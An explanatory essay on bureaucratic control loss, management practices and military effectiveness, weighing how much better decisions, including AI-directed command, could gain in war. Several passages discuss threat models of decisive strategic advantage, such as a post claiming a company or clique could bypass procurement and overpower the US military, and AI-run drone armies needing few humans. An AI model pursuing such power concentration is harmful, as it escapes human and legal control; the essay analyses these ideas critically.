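# Bureaucratic failure and the value of better decisions in conflict

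## The question and the terms it needs

Bureaucratic failure is the gap between what a large organisation could do with its people, money and equipment and what it actually does. The causes are familiar from ordinary working life. Instructions change as they pass through layers of managers, reports reach the top late or flattering, purchases take years, and departments guard their budgets. Armies have all of these problems, and their opponents look for them and try to make them worse.

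Historians and political scientists have long asked why some armies fight better than others with similar means. People who study artificial intelligence have since taken an interest too, because an AI system might advise a military staff or even replace it. How much such a system could add depends partly on how much human organisations now waste. People who agree that the waste is large still draw opposite conclusions from it.

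### Two inferences from one fact

One conclusion is that if an army gets half of what its resources allow, a side that removed the waste could double its strength without adding soldiers. A short post, *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, takes this reasoning much further. It assumes that AI will greatly speed up technical progress while military purchasing stays slow. If progress runs at 30 times its recent pace, a three-year purchasing delay leaves an army with equipment about 90 years out of date, which the post rounds to 100. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on its military. The post suggests that a private company or a clique inside the government could potentially defeat that force with $10 billion, a hundredth of the money, by buying current technology outside the official process.

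The early steps are multiplication, so they are correct if the premises are. The last step is a guess, because the post doesn't show why a century of lag would lead to a hundredfold saving. The $10 billion would also have to pay for the training, bases and supply that an established army already has.

The opposite conclusion is that the shortfall is a limit, because even a brilliant commander must work through the same purchasing office and the same tired battalions. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a journal article on military automation, argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because commerce has plentiful data, many chances to train and the rule of law, and that war has far less of each. The article revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas raised in the 1980s against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defence project.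 Parnas observed that military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter and left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile defence battle of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. On this account, the surrounding organisation slows decisions down but also helps make them work, so a machine that bypasses it to avoid the delay loses that help too.

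Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is similarly cautious, but for different reasons. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) places most of the limits outside the bureaucracy: however well an army is administered, opponents adapt, firepower destroys equipment faster than factories replace it, and conquered populations resist.

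Neither conclusion follows from the shortfall alone, and sometimes both are true. A slow purchasing office limits a general who must use it and creates an opportunity for a rival who doesn't have to. Much of the argument therefore depends on who can bypass the organisation and what they lose by doing so.

### The terms

*Decision quality* is how well a choice serves the chooser's aims, given what the chooser could know at the time. The outcome is a poor guide to it. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, a page by the consultancy SDG, gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home without an accident but has still made a bad decision. Walls (2016), in *What's a Good Decision*, adds that people who grade decisions afterwards can see the results of the chosen option but never those of the rejected one. This problem is common throughout military history. Germany's victory over France in 1940,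 for example, does not settle whether the attack was a wise gamble. Weisiger points out that if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have sent forces to the Ardennes and encircled the attackers.

*Execution* is everything between a decision and its effect: orders, supply, training, coordination and checking. A sound order to cross a river at dawn fails if the bridging equipment arrives at noon. Execution overlaps somewhat with decision quality. The University of Texas's McCombs School of Business lists commitment to action as one of six elements of a good decision, and a commander who picks a plan his troops cannot carry out has chosen badly. A workable rule is to ask what the commander could have known. If everyone at headquarters knew that the bridging unit was always late, the fault lies in the decision.

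*Recoverable loss* is the part of an organisation's shortfall that better management could remove without giving up something its leaders value more. Some shortfalls don't qualify, because armies sometimes fight below their best on purpose. Millett, Murray and Watman (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations*, define a fully effective military as one that gets the most combat power from the resources "physically and politically available". American troops in Vietnam, they suggest, might have fought better at the tactical level by closing with the enemy more often and relying less on indirect fire such as artillery. Casualties would probably have risen, and the war's political position at home would have suffered. Better management cannot recover a loss of that kind. They also describe a simpler failure in Italy, which outspent France on its forces between 1935 and 1938. The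 Italian services showed no interest in an aerial torpedo that the Whitehead firm had developed at Fiume, and the weapon eventually went to the Germans. The refusal appears to have gained Italy nothing, which makes the loss recoverable.

A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the whole process, so improving other steps changes the result little. In the standard illustration, from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Similarly, if a brigade needs 10 hours to plan an attack and then 30 hours to move its units into place, software that planned instantly would cut the total from 40 hours to 30. Better planning could then reduce the total further only by finding a quicker way to move the units.

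In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists what he expects to limit even very capable AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people and laws, and physics. He finds it equally implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and that it would add very little.

*Combat effectiveness* is how much a force achieves in combat with given numbers and weapons. A more effective force can still lose. The Soviet Union won the Winter War of 1939–40, but Millett and colleagues judge that the Finns, who had far less to work with, were more effective at the operational level, where commanders organise campaigns. Combat effectiveness is also narrower than the effectiveness of a whole military system. The encyclopedia entry *Combat Effectiveness* places it within a larger framework in which national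 politics must first produce the leaders, manpower, weapons, supplies and public support.

A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for one side to impose its aims on its rivals despite their resistance. Writers on AI often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stronger notion of "decisive strategic advantage", which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A side can have a decisive advantage over one neighbour without being close to world domination, but even this weaker standard is hard to meet. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the form of government it wanted in either country.

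### Why only the gap between the sides counts

A firm that wastes half its budget is poorer for it whatever its competitors do. In war the same waste may cost nothing, provided the enemy is equally wasteful. Let $R$ stand for a side's resources and $e$ for the fraction of them that it turns into fighting power. The strength of side A relative to side B is then

$$\frac{e_A R_A}{e_B R_B}.$$

If the two sides have equal resources and equal waste, the ratio is 1, whether both work at 25% efficiency or both at 90%. Reform can gain either side much more at 25%, where the first to reach 75% triples its relative strength, than at 90%, where reaching 100% adds about 11%. A failure common to both armies therefore doesn't change the balance between them, but whichever side removes it first can gain a large advantage. If the other side then makes the same reform, the ratio returns to 1.

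The formula is crude. Millett and colleagues say the aggregate effect cannot be calculated precisely, since the inputs include morale, geography and political capital as well as guns. But the formula shows why a large absolute improvement may leave the balance of a war unchanged.

A lead can also stop being decisive as the world changes. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that a drone swarm controlled by AI might well defeat a present-day company of soldiers, but by the time such swarms exist the company will probably have changed too, just as nobody who could build machine guns kept fighting with spears. The article acknowledges lopsided contests such as Cortés in Mexico and the Battle of Omdurman, but calls them outliers that armies have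 strong incentives not to repeat.

Weisiger expects the same pattern from advanced AI. AI would widen the gap between militaries that use it well and those unprepared for modern battle, whose weakness the Iraq War had already exposed. The gain against an advanced military without artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would be real but smaller.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei worries that a rival might be unable to catch up. If one country's military controlled a huge population of AI systems, each more capable than the best human experts, and other countries had nothing equivalent, he finds it hard to see how they could defend themselves. He compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. He argues that a country could counter drones with its own drones, and improve its cyberdefence, only if it had comparably powerful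 AI. He also worries that the leader's advantage would grow by itself, because each generation of AI can help to build the next. Amodei and Weisiger both treat the advantage as relative, but they differ on how large the gap between the two sides is likely to be and whether the side behind would have time to respond.

### Three kinds of decision-maker

"Better decisions" could come from a gifted human leader, from a human staff that uses AI, or from an AI that directs its own agents and machines. Evidence about one applies poorly to the others because each has a different bottleneck.

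A gifted human leader's main limits are attention and the hierarchy below. *What fully automated firms will look like* uses the example of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who cannot directly oversee some 200,000 employees. He gets filtered reports, dashboards and summaries, so his picture of the company is necessarily incomplete. A general has the same problem, and also faces an enemy trying to make the reports worse. Economists call the share of a leader's intention that is lost between the layers *control loss*, and have a formal account of it. A more talented leader does little to reduce it, because a better plan still passes through the same layers.

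A human staff with AI tools can relieve part of that burden. An article in Asia Times, whose author ran experiments at Marine Corps University, describes AI agents that read doctrinal manuals, draft operational plans and generate courses of action, meaning proposed plans that assign forces to tasks. People remain in the loop and issue commands faster. But when drafting takes less time, work is likely to pile up with the officers who must check and approve the drafts, or with the units that must carry them out. Such an arrangement has been used in the field in the 2026 Iran war. Adoption is a further obstacle. War on the Rocks published a scenario, its logic drawn from historical case studies, in which old routines and antiquated organisations block officers who want to use new information technology.

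An AI that directs its own agents would change the organisation itself. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) considers a future AI that takes over central decision-making for entire organisations and even societies. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes how copies of a single AI chief executive might replace a company's middle managers. The copies would share what they learn almost without loss and pursue one aim, so subordinates would no longer have interests of their own. The essay puts the chance that this picture is roughly right at only 25%.

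The military version needs machines as well as software. The speaker in an interview that Rodriguez published expects command and control to change more dramatically than the drones themselves, with swarms that coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people can. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing others to carry out their orders.

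This third arrangement removes much of the human hierarchy and many of the familiar losses that come with it, but it still depends on physical supply. Weisiger expects heavy losses of equipment in any war between capable opponents, so the rate at which factories replace drones and sensors would limit what the AI could do with them. The problem of divided aims may also shift to the relationship between the government and its AI-run army. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts a sharper conflict of interest between AI managers, who know everything about the firm, and outside shareholders, who know almost nothing. A government that owned an AI-run army would be in roughly the same position as those shareholders. The case for a machine army without bureaucracy also relies heavily on the assumption that the copies would agree with one another.

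### Four questions for the evidence

The choice between "room for gain" and "limit" depends on four questions, and a favourable answer to one matters little unless the other answers are favourable too.

The size of the loss depends on what an army is compared with. Any army looks hopeless next to a perfect organisation, which has never existed. Using the best existing army as the standard misses the faults that all armies share.

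Estimating how much of the loss is recoverable requires distinguishing mistakes, such as Italy ignoring the torpedo, from deliberate trade-offs, such as American commanders in Vietnam choosing to avoid casualties. Some checks, approvals and duplicate units prevent accidents or coups, though they often look like waste from outside.

How fast could anyone recover the value lost to bureaucratic failure? Amodei expects intelligence to run into many obstacles at first and to find ways around more of them over time. This progress helps a side only if it comes before the war and before the rival's own reform.

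Would the gain from better decisions survive the opponent's response? Weisiger describes how both sides in Ukraine responded to the growing importance of drones with jamming and simple netting.

These questions change the argument for a $10 billion conquest. The loss is enormous if progress runs 30 times faster while purchasing stays as slow as it is now. An actor willing to ignore the law on who may buy weapons could recover it. How quickly is less certain, because the challenger has to build a working force from nothing and in secret. The post itself recommends much faster military purchasing and closer monitoring for secret weapons programmes, and a government that did either would reduce the opportunity the calculation depends on.

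## Theories of why large organisations lose what their leaders decide

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the standard formal account of control loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), where he tried to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Part of his answer came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, 18 people each copied the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, yet the people retelling the stories often believed they had left out nothing that mattered.

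### Williamson's model

An army or a firm sends orders down a chain of this kind and reports back up it. In the model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate it, $a$ is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, a number between 0 and 1. Each manager has $s$ direct subordinates, a number known as the *span of control*. With $N$ people at the bottom, the number of levels is

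$$n = \log_s N + 1,$$

and an order takes $n-1$ steps to get down. Williamson assumed that every step loses the same fraction and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The share of the intended effort that survives is then $a^{\,n-1}$.

An organisation with 15,625 people at the bottom and five subordinates per manager has seven levels, so an order from the top takes six steps to reach the bottom. The values of $a$ below are illustrative, since none is given in the model.

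| Steps | $a$ | Share that survives | Span needed | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 53% | 5 | 3,906 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 74% | 5 | 3,906 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 66% | about 11 | about 1,535 |

Raising $a$ from 0.90 to 0.95 would look minor in a single manager, but it gives the organisation 38% more of what its leader intended, because the improvement repeats at all six steps. Cutting two steps gains 23% and saves more than 2,000 managers' salaries, but each remaining manager must supervise about 11 people instead of 5, and the calculation assumes that they do it just as well. If the extra load pushes $a$ below about 0.85, the flatter organisation delivers less than the tall one did. Williamson knew of this problem and developed a version in which $a$ depends on the span. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against the cost of slow decisions and concludes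 that spans should generally widen towards the bottom.

The limit on a firm's size comes from wages. With $a = 0.90$ and a span of five, another layer multiplies the workforce by 5 but output by only 4.5. The wage bill grows about as fast as the workforce, so eventually a new layer costs more than it earns. A state at war might keep adding layers past that point, because it may accept a poor return per soldier as long as total strength still rises.

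By the same formula, if a new commander's plans are 20% better and $a$ stays the same, the result is also 20% better, because the hierarchy loses 47% of any plan, good or poor. Control loss of this kind is therefore not a true bottleneck, because better decisions at the top still improve results. The formula may overstate that improvement, though, if the better plans are also more complex. Haeffele and Hobson explain in *Inside Leviathan* that the economist Gordon Tullock thought errors multiply with both the complexity of a message and the number of people who relay it. A plan that needs exact timing from 40 units may reach the bottom of the hierarchy more distorted than a crude one.

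Williamson expected control loss even where everyone shares the leader's aims, so more obedient subordinates wouldn't solve the problem. Faster transmission doesn't make a relayed message more accurate either. It helps only if the leader uses it to skip layers and speak directly to the people at the bottom, which takes time that leaders don't have.

### Limited attention

A commander who worked ten hours a day and dealt with all 15,625 people personally would have 2.3 seconds per day for each. With five direct subordinates, the commander would have two hours for each. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (Hart and Moore, 1999) models a firm with the same constraint. Its owners have ultimate authority but too little time to exercise it, so they must delegate.

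Herbert Simon, the theorist most closely associated with this limit, argued in the 1950s that managers cannot find and compare every option, so they *satisfice*, or settle for one that is good enough. For example, a staff with an hour to route a supply convoy takes the first road that can bear the trucks, without finding out whether another is quicker.

A more capable leader gets through more work in an hour, but the improvement is small compared with the size of the organisation. Coyne writes in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction* that Tullock thought senior officials would need hundreds of times the talent of their juniors to process everything relevant. Faster information can make matters worse, since a leader who receives twice as many reports has half as much time for each. Obedience doesn't help much either, and it does harm if subordinates refer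 every question upwards to be safe.

Filtering what reaches the leader does help. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) lists sorting incoming cases and condensing long documents among the things AI systems offer overloaded managers. But whoever selects what the leader sees acquires some of the leader's authority, even if the organisation chart doesn't show it. When the filter is a commercial AI system, some of that authority passes to the vendor, because the vendor's training fixes priorities that the customer cannot inspect or renegotiate.

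Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, which steers a model towards aims its developer chose, such as safety and honesty. Across 20 two-option decisions, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave good reason to. The study used written scenarios rather than real decisions in a headquarters, so it shows that the effect exists but not how much it would matter to a general.

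### Knowledge that stays at the bottom

Even a leader with unlimited time would lack facts that nobody had reported. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945. He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that only the people on the spot have it. Markets can use this knowledge because prices let people act on it without first explaining it to a planner.

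Armies have no such mechanism for most of what they do. Coyne repeats Tullock's question of why the US Army struggled to coordinate spare parts for a largely standardised fleet of vehicles, when private motorists with every kind of car had little trouble finding parts.

Coyne's main example is the American occupation of Iraq. In 2003 Paul Bremer, who headed the occupation authority, dismissed thousands of members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from government and military posts and banned them from returning. They took with them much of the practical knowledge of how the country ran, and the insurgency grew stronger. Coyne attributes the mistake partly to the size of Bremer's organisation. That seems too kind to Bremer, since by Coyne's own account Bremer and the policymakers in Washington did not consult people on the ground. If they could have learned what they needed by asking, the fault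 was in the decision rather than the hierarchy.

Leaders' intellect cannot make up for facts they don't have. Faster reporting helps with information that is easy to write down, such as fuel stocks or a battalion's position, but much less with an officer's sense of which local official keeps his word. Obedience makes this loss of local knowledge worse. David Petraeus, then a major general in Iraq, defied Bremer's orders and set up employment programmes for the dismissed Baathists. A more obedient general would have carried out the policy without using whatever he knew about its effects.

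The usual military remedy is to let the people who have the knowledge decide. After 1975 the US Army borrowed from the German tradition of *Auftragstaktik*, and its 1986 field manual emphasised "mission orders", under which senior commanders concentrate on strategy and operations and leave as much implementation as possible to the lowest levels. The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) notes that fire support, intelligence and logistics all create pressure to centralise command again. Many units draw on the same guns and trucks, and somebody has to decide who gets them first. Delegation therefore makes coordination harder and gives subordinates more freedom to pursue their own aims.

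### Subordinates with their own aims

Tullock, who spent nine years in the US foreign service before writing about bureaucracy, argued that a government department cannot judge employees by what they add to profit, as a private firm partly can. In his account, promotion therefore depends on pleasing superiors, and ambitious officials learn to report what those superiors like to hear.

Another economist, Anthony Downs, in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), sorted officials by what they want. "Climbers" seek power, income and prestige, while "conservers" want to keep what they have and so resist change. Others are loyal to something larger than themselves. A "zealot" serves a narrow cause, as Billy Mitchell served military aviation. An "advocate" serves an organisation, and a "statesman" serves the nation, though even statesmen enjoy influence for its own sake.

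All officials distort the orders they pass down and the reports they pass up, and Downs thought that these distortions often accumulate instead of cancelling out. In a tall hierarchy, much of what junior officials do may have nothing to do with the leaders' goals, while the leaders receive optimistic reports that reflect their preconceptions.

For example, Haeffele and Hobson observe that agencies tend to spend their whole budget rather than risk a smaller one next year. The people in the chain understand an instruction to save money but benefit from distorting it, whereas the garbling in Williamson's model is accidental.

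Faster reporting achieves little because it only delivers flattering reports sooner. In *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior*, Stockfisch (1976) described organisations that work towards a formal goal while trying not to collect the information they need to reach it. In a report for the Pentagon's research agency, Stockfisch argued that the quality of information in American defence management would not improve until somebody dealt with the incentives of the people producing it.

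A clever leader can do more about poor incentives than about limited attention or missing local knowledge, because leaders can design incentives. Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, prove that the extra incentive problems created by delegation can disappear if the organisation makes contracts in a particular order and adequately monitors what each person contributes to the joint result. An army would find this monitoring hard, because in peacetime it has no battles in which to observe anyone's contribution.

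Tullock proposed using unannounced random checks to supervise employees with fewer resources. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) later formalised the idea, arguing that if employees can't tell when someone is watching, control loss doesn't limit a firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, citing a mathematical refutation published in 1981. Supervision also needs supervisors, and Downs proposed a law that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. His examples were the US Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office.

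Truly obedient subordinates would remove this source of loss by definition. Downs expected bureaus to look for such people by hiring those who already share the bureau's goals, because changing an adult's deeper goals is risky and expensive. But like-minded people are likely to overlook the same things. If the leader instead seeks obedience through tight control, the staff may stop trying. Freeland and Zuckerman Sivan, in *The Problems and Promise of Hierarchy*, list the alienating effect of hierarchical control among the reasons it is puzzling that firms dominate the economy. AI subordinates might avoid some of these problems if they did share the leader's aim.

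### Routines and bargaining

Even when everyone in a government is loyal and well informed, it can fail to do what its leader wants, because it can only do what its departments have practised. The political scientist Graham Allison, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), contrasted three ways of explaining what a government does. One treats the state as a single rational actor. The "organizational process" model explains its actions by the routines of its departments, and the "bureaucratic politics" model explains them by bargaining among the people who lead those departments. Large organisations need standard procedures to coordinate thousands of people, so a leader in a crisis chooses from a short list of rehearsed actions.

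Allison uses Pearl Harbor to show organisational routine at its worst. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, reports of Japanese ship movements and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. The Navy nevertheless followed the same routine on 7 December as it had the day before. The pattern recurred during the Vietnam War, when the US Air Force's tactical arm kept preparing for combat with enemy aircraft although the war called for close support of ground troops.

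At Pearl Harbor, the warnings had already arrived and the sailors were carrying out their standing orders, so neither more information nor more obedience would have helped much. A better leader could have changed the routine, but mostly in advance, since a fleet needs time to rehearse a new one. Allison thought that organisations usually change gradually, with dramatic reform only after a major crisis. Abolishing routines would do more harm than good, because large numbers of people improvising separately tend to get in each other's way.

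Bargaining between departments causes a different failure, in which policy becomes a compromise that nobody would have chosen. Before the invasion of Iraq, according to Coyne, the State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense fought for control of policy. Pentagon officials shut a peace-operations office out of meetings and ignored its memos, and the war began without a clear, widely accepted plan for what would follow. A leader with enough authority could have settled the dispute by choosing a side, but faster information would have given both sides newer evidence to argue with.

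Rivalry between departments has some value, even though the dispute would have ended if they had obeyed at once. Park draws on economic theory to argue that advocates present selective evidence, and that competition restrains this because each has reason to expose what the other left out. A leader who silences one department may hear only the other's version.

Allison's framework has had persistent critics. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of it and found that it did not explain the crisis and left some earlier conceptual problems unresolved. Bendor and Hammond, in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that the bargaining model leaves out hierarchy. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary, so the two don't bargain as equals. They also think Allison misread Simon on routines.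 In Simon's account, procedures and the division of labour let people of limited ability reach sensible results that none of them could reach alone.

### What rules and checks are for

Downs similarly saw a use for much of what people dislike about bureaucracy. Rules save an organisation from deciding the same question thousands of times. Inertia is often sensible, because changing the behaviour of a large organisation takes so many resources that most proposals aren't worth it. Even duplicate reporting channels help senior officials find out how distorted the official reports are.

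Duplication can make a report much more likely to reach the top of an organisation intact. Suppose a yes-or-no report must pass through six layers, each with a 90% chance of passing it on correctly. If we count the report as lost once any layer gets it wrong, it reaches the top intact 53% of the time. If each layer instead receives three independent reports and goes with the majority, each step is right 97% of the time and 84% of reports get through intact, though this requires three times as much reporting.

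This weakens one of the defences of Williamson's model. The economists Marris and Mueller had argued that monitoring could stop errors from building up, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true of a single copy, but comparing several copies can often reveal what the original was. The gain depends on the errors being independent. Three officers who all want to please the same general will tend to shade their reports in the same direction, so the second and third reports add little.

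Checks also guard against theft and favouritism. For example, an officer who can order fuel without a countersignature could order it and then sell it. Tullock suspected that committees exist largely for this reason, because private agendas are harder to push through when several people must agree. Haeffele and Hobson add that endless meetings may be useful because their slowness gives people time to stop a bad idea.

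Whether an organisation gains by removing a check depends on what the check catches. For example, if 20 of 1,000 requests for air strikes name the wrong target and a reviewer catches 18 of them, removing the reviewer speeds up the 980 sound requests but lets 18 more mistaken ones through. A commander who would accept those mistakes in an emergency might not accept them on an ordinary day. The time spent on review is a recoverable loss only if the organisation can do without the protection that review provides.

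Many layers add no protection, however. Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy* argues that excess layers in the US federal government reduce accountability and performance, citing security problems at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Former senator Warren Rudman had called for a semi-autonomous agency there with much simpler lines of authority. When many officials share responsibility for security, each can assume that another has dealt with a problem.

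### Weaknesses of the models

Williamson assumes that every step loses the same fraction, so his model cannot show which steps lose the most. In a six-step chain where five steps pass on 98% and one passes on only 60%, about 54% survives, almost the same as if every step passed on 90%. But raising the weak step to 90% increases the total to 81%, while perfecting one step in the uniform chain increases it only to 59%. In the first chain, a reformer who retrained every manager equally would waste most of the effort, because most of the loss occurs at one step. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* partly relaxes the assumption by simulating hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, including cases where control deteriorates from level to level. It also assesses remedies such as mentoring and dual hierarchies.

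The basic model also leaves out time, so nobody in it learns. Real staffs rehearse and discover which officers need a written order, which should raise $a$. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn included time, but in their simulation a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions and gets worse answers. Control collapsed permanently in 8 of 10 runs of 100 decisions each, and they argue that every organisation must eventually lose control permanently.

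The result depends heavily on how the quality of an answer is assumed to vary with the quality of the question. In an earlier version of the model, answer quality was directly proportional to question quality, and no collapse appeared. They considered this unrealistic and, partly because of Bartlett's experiments, raised question quality to the power of 1.2, which produced the collapses. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing. Many real managers also discover that their reports are wrong by inspecting the shop floor in person, which the model's boss never does.

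Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of his 2002 doctoral thesis, notes that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy, and treats this as a sign of real limits. Walmart and Amazon each employ more than a million people today, and several armies have been larger still. These examples rule out a fixed ceiling on size, but they are consistent with Williamson's equation, in which the limit depends on $a$. At $a = 0.90$, the chief executive of a ten-level company would get 39% of what he intended. At $a = 0.99$, he would get 91%, leaving little for better management to recover. The equation doesn't determine $a$, so the loss in a real organisation has to be measured.

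## Measurements and trials of management in firms and public agencies

Economists studying how well organisations run usually look at *management practices*, meaning the routines for setting targets, monitoring work, fixing problems and rewarding or moving staff. An outsider can observe these routines far more easily than how much of an order is still followed after passing through six layers of hierarchy. Almost every firm has some version of them, so researchers can compare thousands of firms to see whether those with better routines produce more.

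### How the World Management Survey scores a firm

Much of the evidence comes from the World Management Survey, which Bloom, Lemos and colleagues describe in detail in *Management and Productivity in the Private Sector*. The survey scores 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and averages the scores. The practices cover how a firm monitors its operations and uses what it learns, whether it sets sensible targets and acts when it misses them, and whether it hires, promotes and rewards people on merit.

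Business students telephone plant managers and ask open questions, such as how they monitor production. The managers don't know that they are being scored, so they have less reason to exaggerate. The interviewers know a firm's name and industry but not its results, which keeps them from scoring it highly just because it is profitable. By the time of the report, they had covered more than 12,000 organisations in 35 countries, including factories, shops, hospitals and schools. American manufacturers had the highest average score, followed by Japanese, German and Swedish ones. India and China scored well below them, and several African countries scored lowest.

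The survey leaves out strategy because its designers did not feel able to judge which choices about innovation, marketing or finance are better on average. It covers only practices that help a firm deliver its existing products more efficiently. A factory could therefore score 5 on every practice while making a product that nobody wants to buy, because the scores measure execution much more than decision quality.

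The scoring also assumes that more of each practice is better. Many organisational economists disagree, because they think the right practice depends on a firm's circumstances. Promotion by seniority looks like bad management, for instance, but it might raise output in a firm where ambitious employees would otherwise spend their time lobbying the boss. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, call this the "design" view and compare it with the view that good management works like a technology, raising output in almost any firm that adopts it. The technology view fits their data better overall, but they tested a very simple version of the design view, and it still explains some patterns, especially in how firms balance monitoring against incentives.

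### How much of the productivity gap management explains

The outcome these studies try to explain is *total factor productivity*, which is how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour, equipment and other inputs. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen write a firm's revenue as

$$A K^a L^b M^c,$$

where $K$ is physical capital, $L$ is labour, $M$ is the quality of management and $A$ covers everything else that affects efficiency. The exponent $c$ shows how strongly revenue responds to management. Given an estimate of $c$ and the difference in $M$ between two firms, one can calculate how much of the productivity gap between them comes from management.

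One estimate attributes about 30% of productivity gaps to management, both between countries and between firms within a country. The survey report from the same research programme attributes to management a quarter of the average gap between the United States and other countries, and about a third of the gap between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity in the United States and Britain.

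These shares are easier to judge as changes in output. Within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile has almost twice the total factor productivity of one at the 10th. If we treat the ratio as exactly two and apply the 30% to the gap in logarithms, giving the weak plant the strong plant's management would multiply its output from the same inputs by $2^{0.3}$, an increase of about 23%. Removing the other causes of the gap would multiply output by a further 1.62.

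This calculation treats management as the cause, which a survey alone can't establish. Profitable firms may attract better managers, or have more money to spend on tidy procedures. When researchers follow the same firms over several years, they can remove the effect of constant differences between firms. The link between management and productivity then weakens but doesn't disappear.

In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 manufacturing plants with the US Census Bureau, comparing plants within firms as well as between them. Management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, similar to the share for research and development and twice the share for information technology. If management explained a fifth of the same twofold gap, it would account for about 15% more output.

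Differences between plants in the same firm accounted for 40% of the variation in management, even though those plants have the same chief executive and board. Some of these differences may be sensible, since a plant that makes one product in bulk needs different routines from one that takes special orders. But the finding suggests that a capable leader can run some plants well and others badly, and that a firm could gain a lot by bringing its worst plants up to the standard of its best.

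### A trial in Indian textile mills

In 2008, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues recruited 17 textile firms near Mumbai, with 28 plants between them, for the trial reported in *Does Management Matter?* To separate cause from correlation, they randomly chose 11 of the firms to receive free help from an international consultancy. According to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the consultants found that the factory floors were often dirty and the stores of yarn and spare parts frequently had no formal system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that checking and mending took up 19% of the workforce.

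The consultants first spent about 15 days in every plant, including those of the six comparison firms. They set up measurements of output, quality and stock, and gave each plant a list of recommendations. They then spent four more months, at about 15 days a month per plant, helping the 11 chosen firms put in place 38 practices that were ordinary in American, European and Japanese factories. For example, staff began to record each defect by type and review the records every day, and owners introduced bonuses for good performance.

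Within a year, defects at the chosen plants had fallen by about half, output had risen by 9.4% and productivity by 17%. Over the next three years, their owners opened more new plants than owners in the comparison group. The comparison plants also received the diagnosis and recommendations, so the trial measures the effect of adding hands-on help to advice, and the full effect of hiring consultants was probably larger.

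J-PAL gives the financial gain as $325,000 a year for each plant, whereas the World Management Survey report gives the same sum for each firm and puts the cost of the consulting at about $250,000 per firm. The difference matters because the firms had 1.6 plants on average, but by either figure the consulting would have paid for itself within about nine months. The sample is small, so one or two unusual firms could have shifted the results considerably.

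The gain was large for one firm but modest compared with the productivity gap between India and America. According to J-PAL, India's total factor productivity was about 40% of America's. If every Indian business had made the same 17% improvement, the figure would have risen to about 47%.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the trial and reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Managers had left, and directors lacked the time to keep the routines going. Practices had often spread to other plants of the same firm but seldom to other firms. The researchers measured practices, not profits, so nobody knows how much of the original 17% gain survived.

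In the trials with very small businesses that the survey report reviews, some programmes raised profits, others had no clear effect, and a few did harm. Formal systems for tracking defects or appraising staff are of little use to a firm with one employee. The training also focused more on marketing and pricing than on daily operations, and often came from local firms that may have been less skilled than a global consultancy.

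### American war contractors, 1940–45

The US government ran a much bigger programme during the Second World War. It set up Training Within Industry in August 1940, after the fall of France, because orders for war supplies already exceeded what American factories could produce and the draft was likely to take many of their workers. Any firm with a war contract could apply for free training. Instructors taught three courses, each in five two-hour meetings with groups of at most ten supervisors and managers. *Job Instructions* covered standard procedures, maintenance and safety, *Job Relations* covered managing and motivating workers, and *Job Methods* covered improving production and controlling stock.

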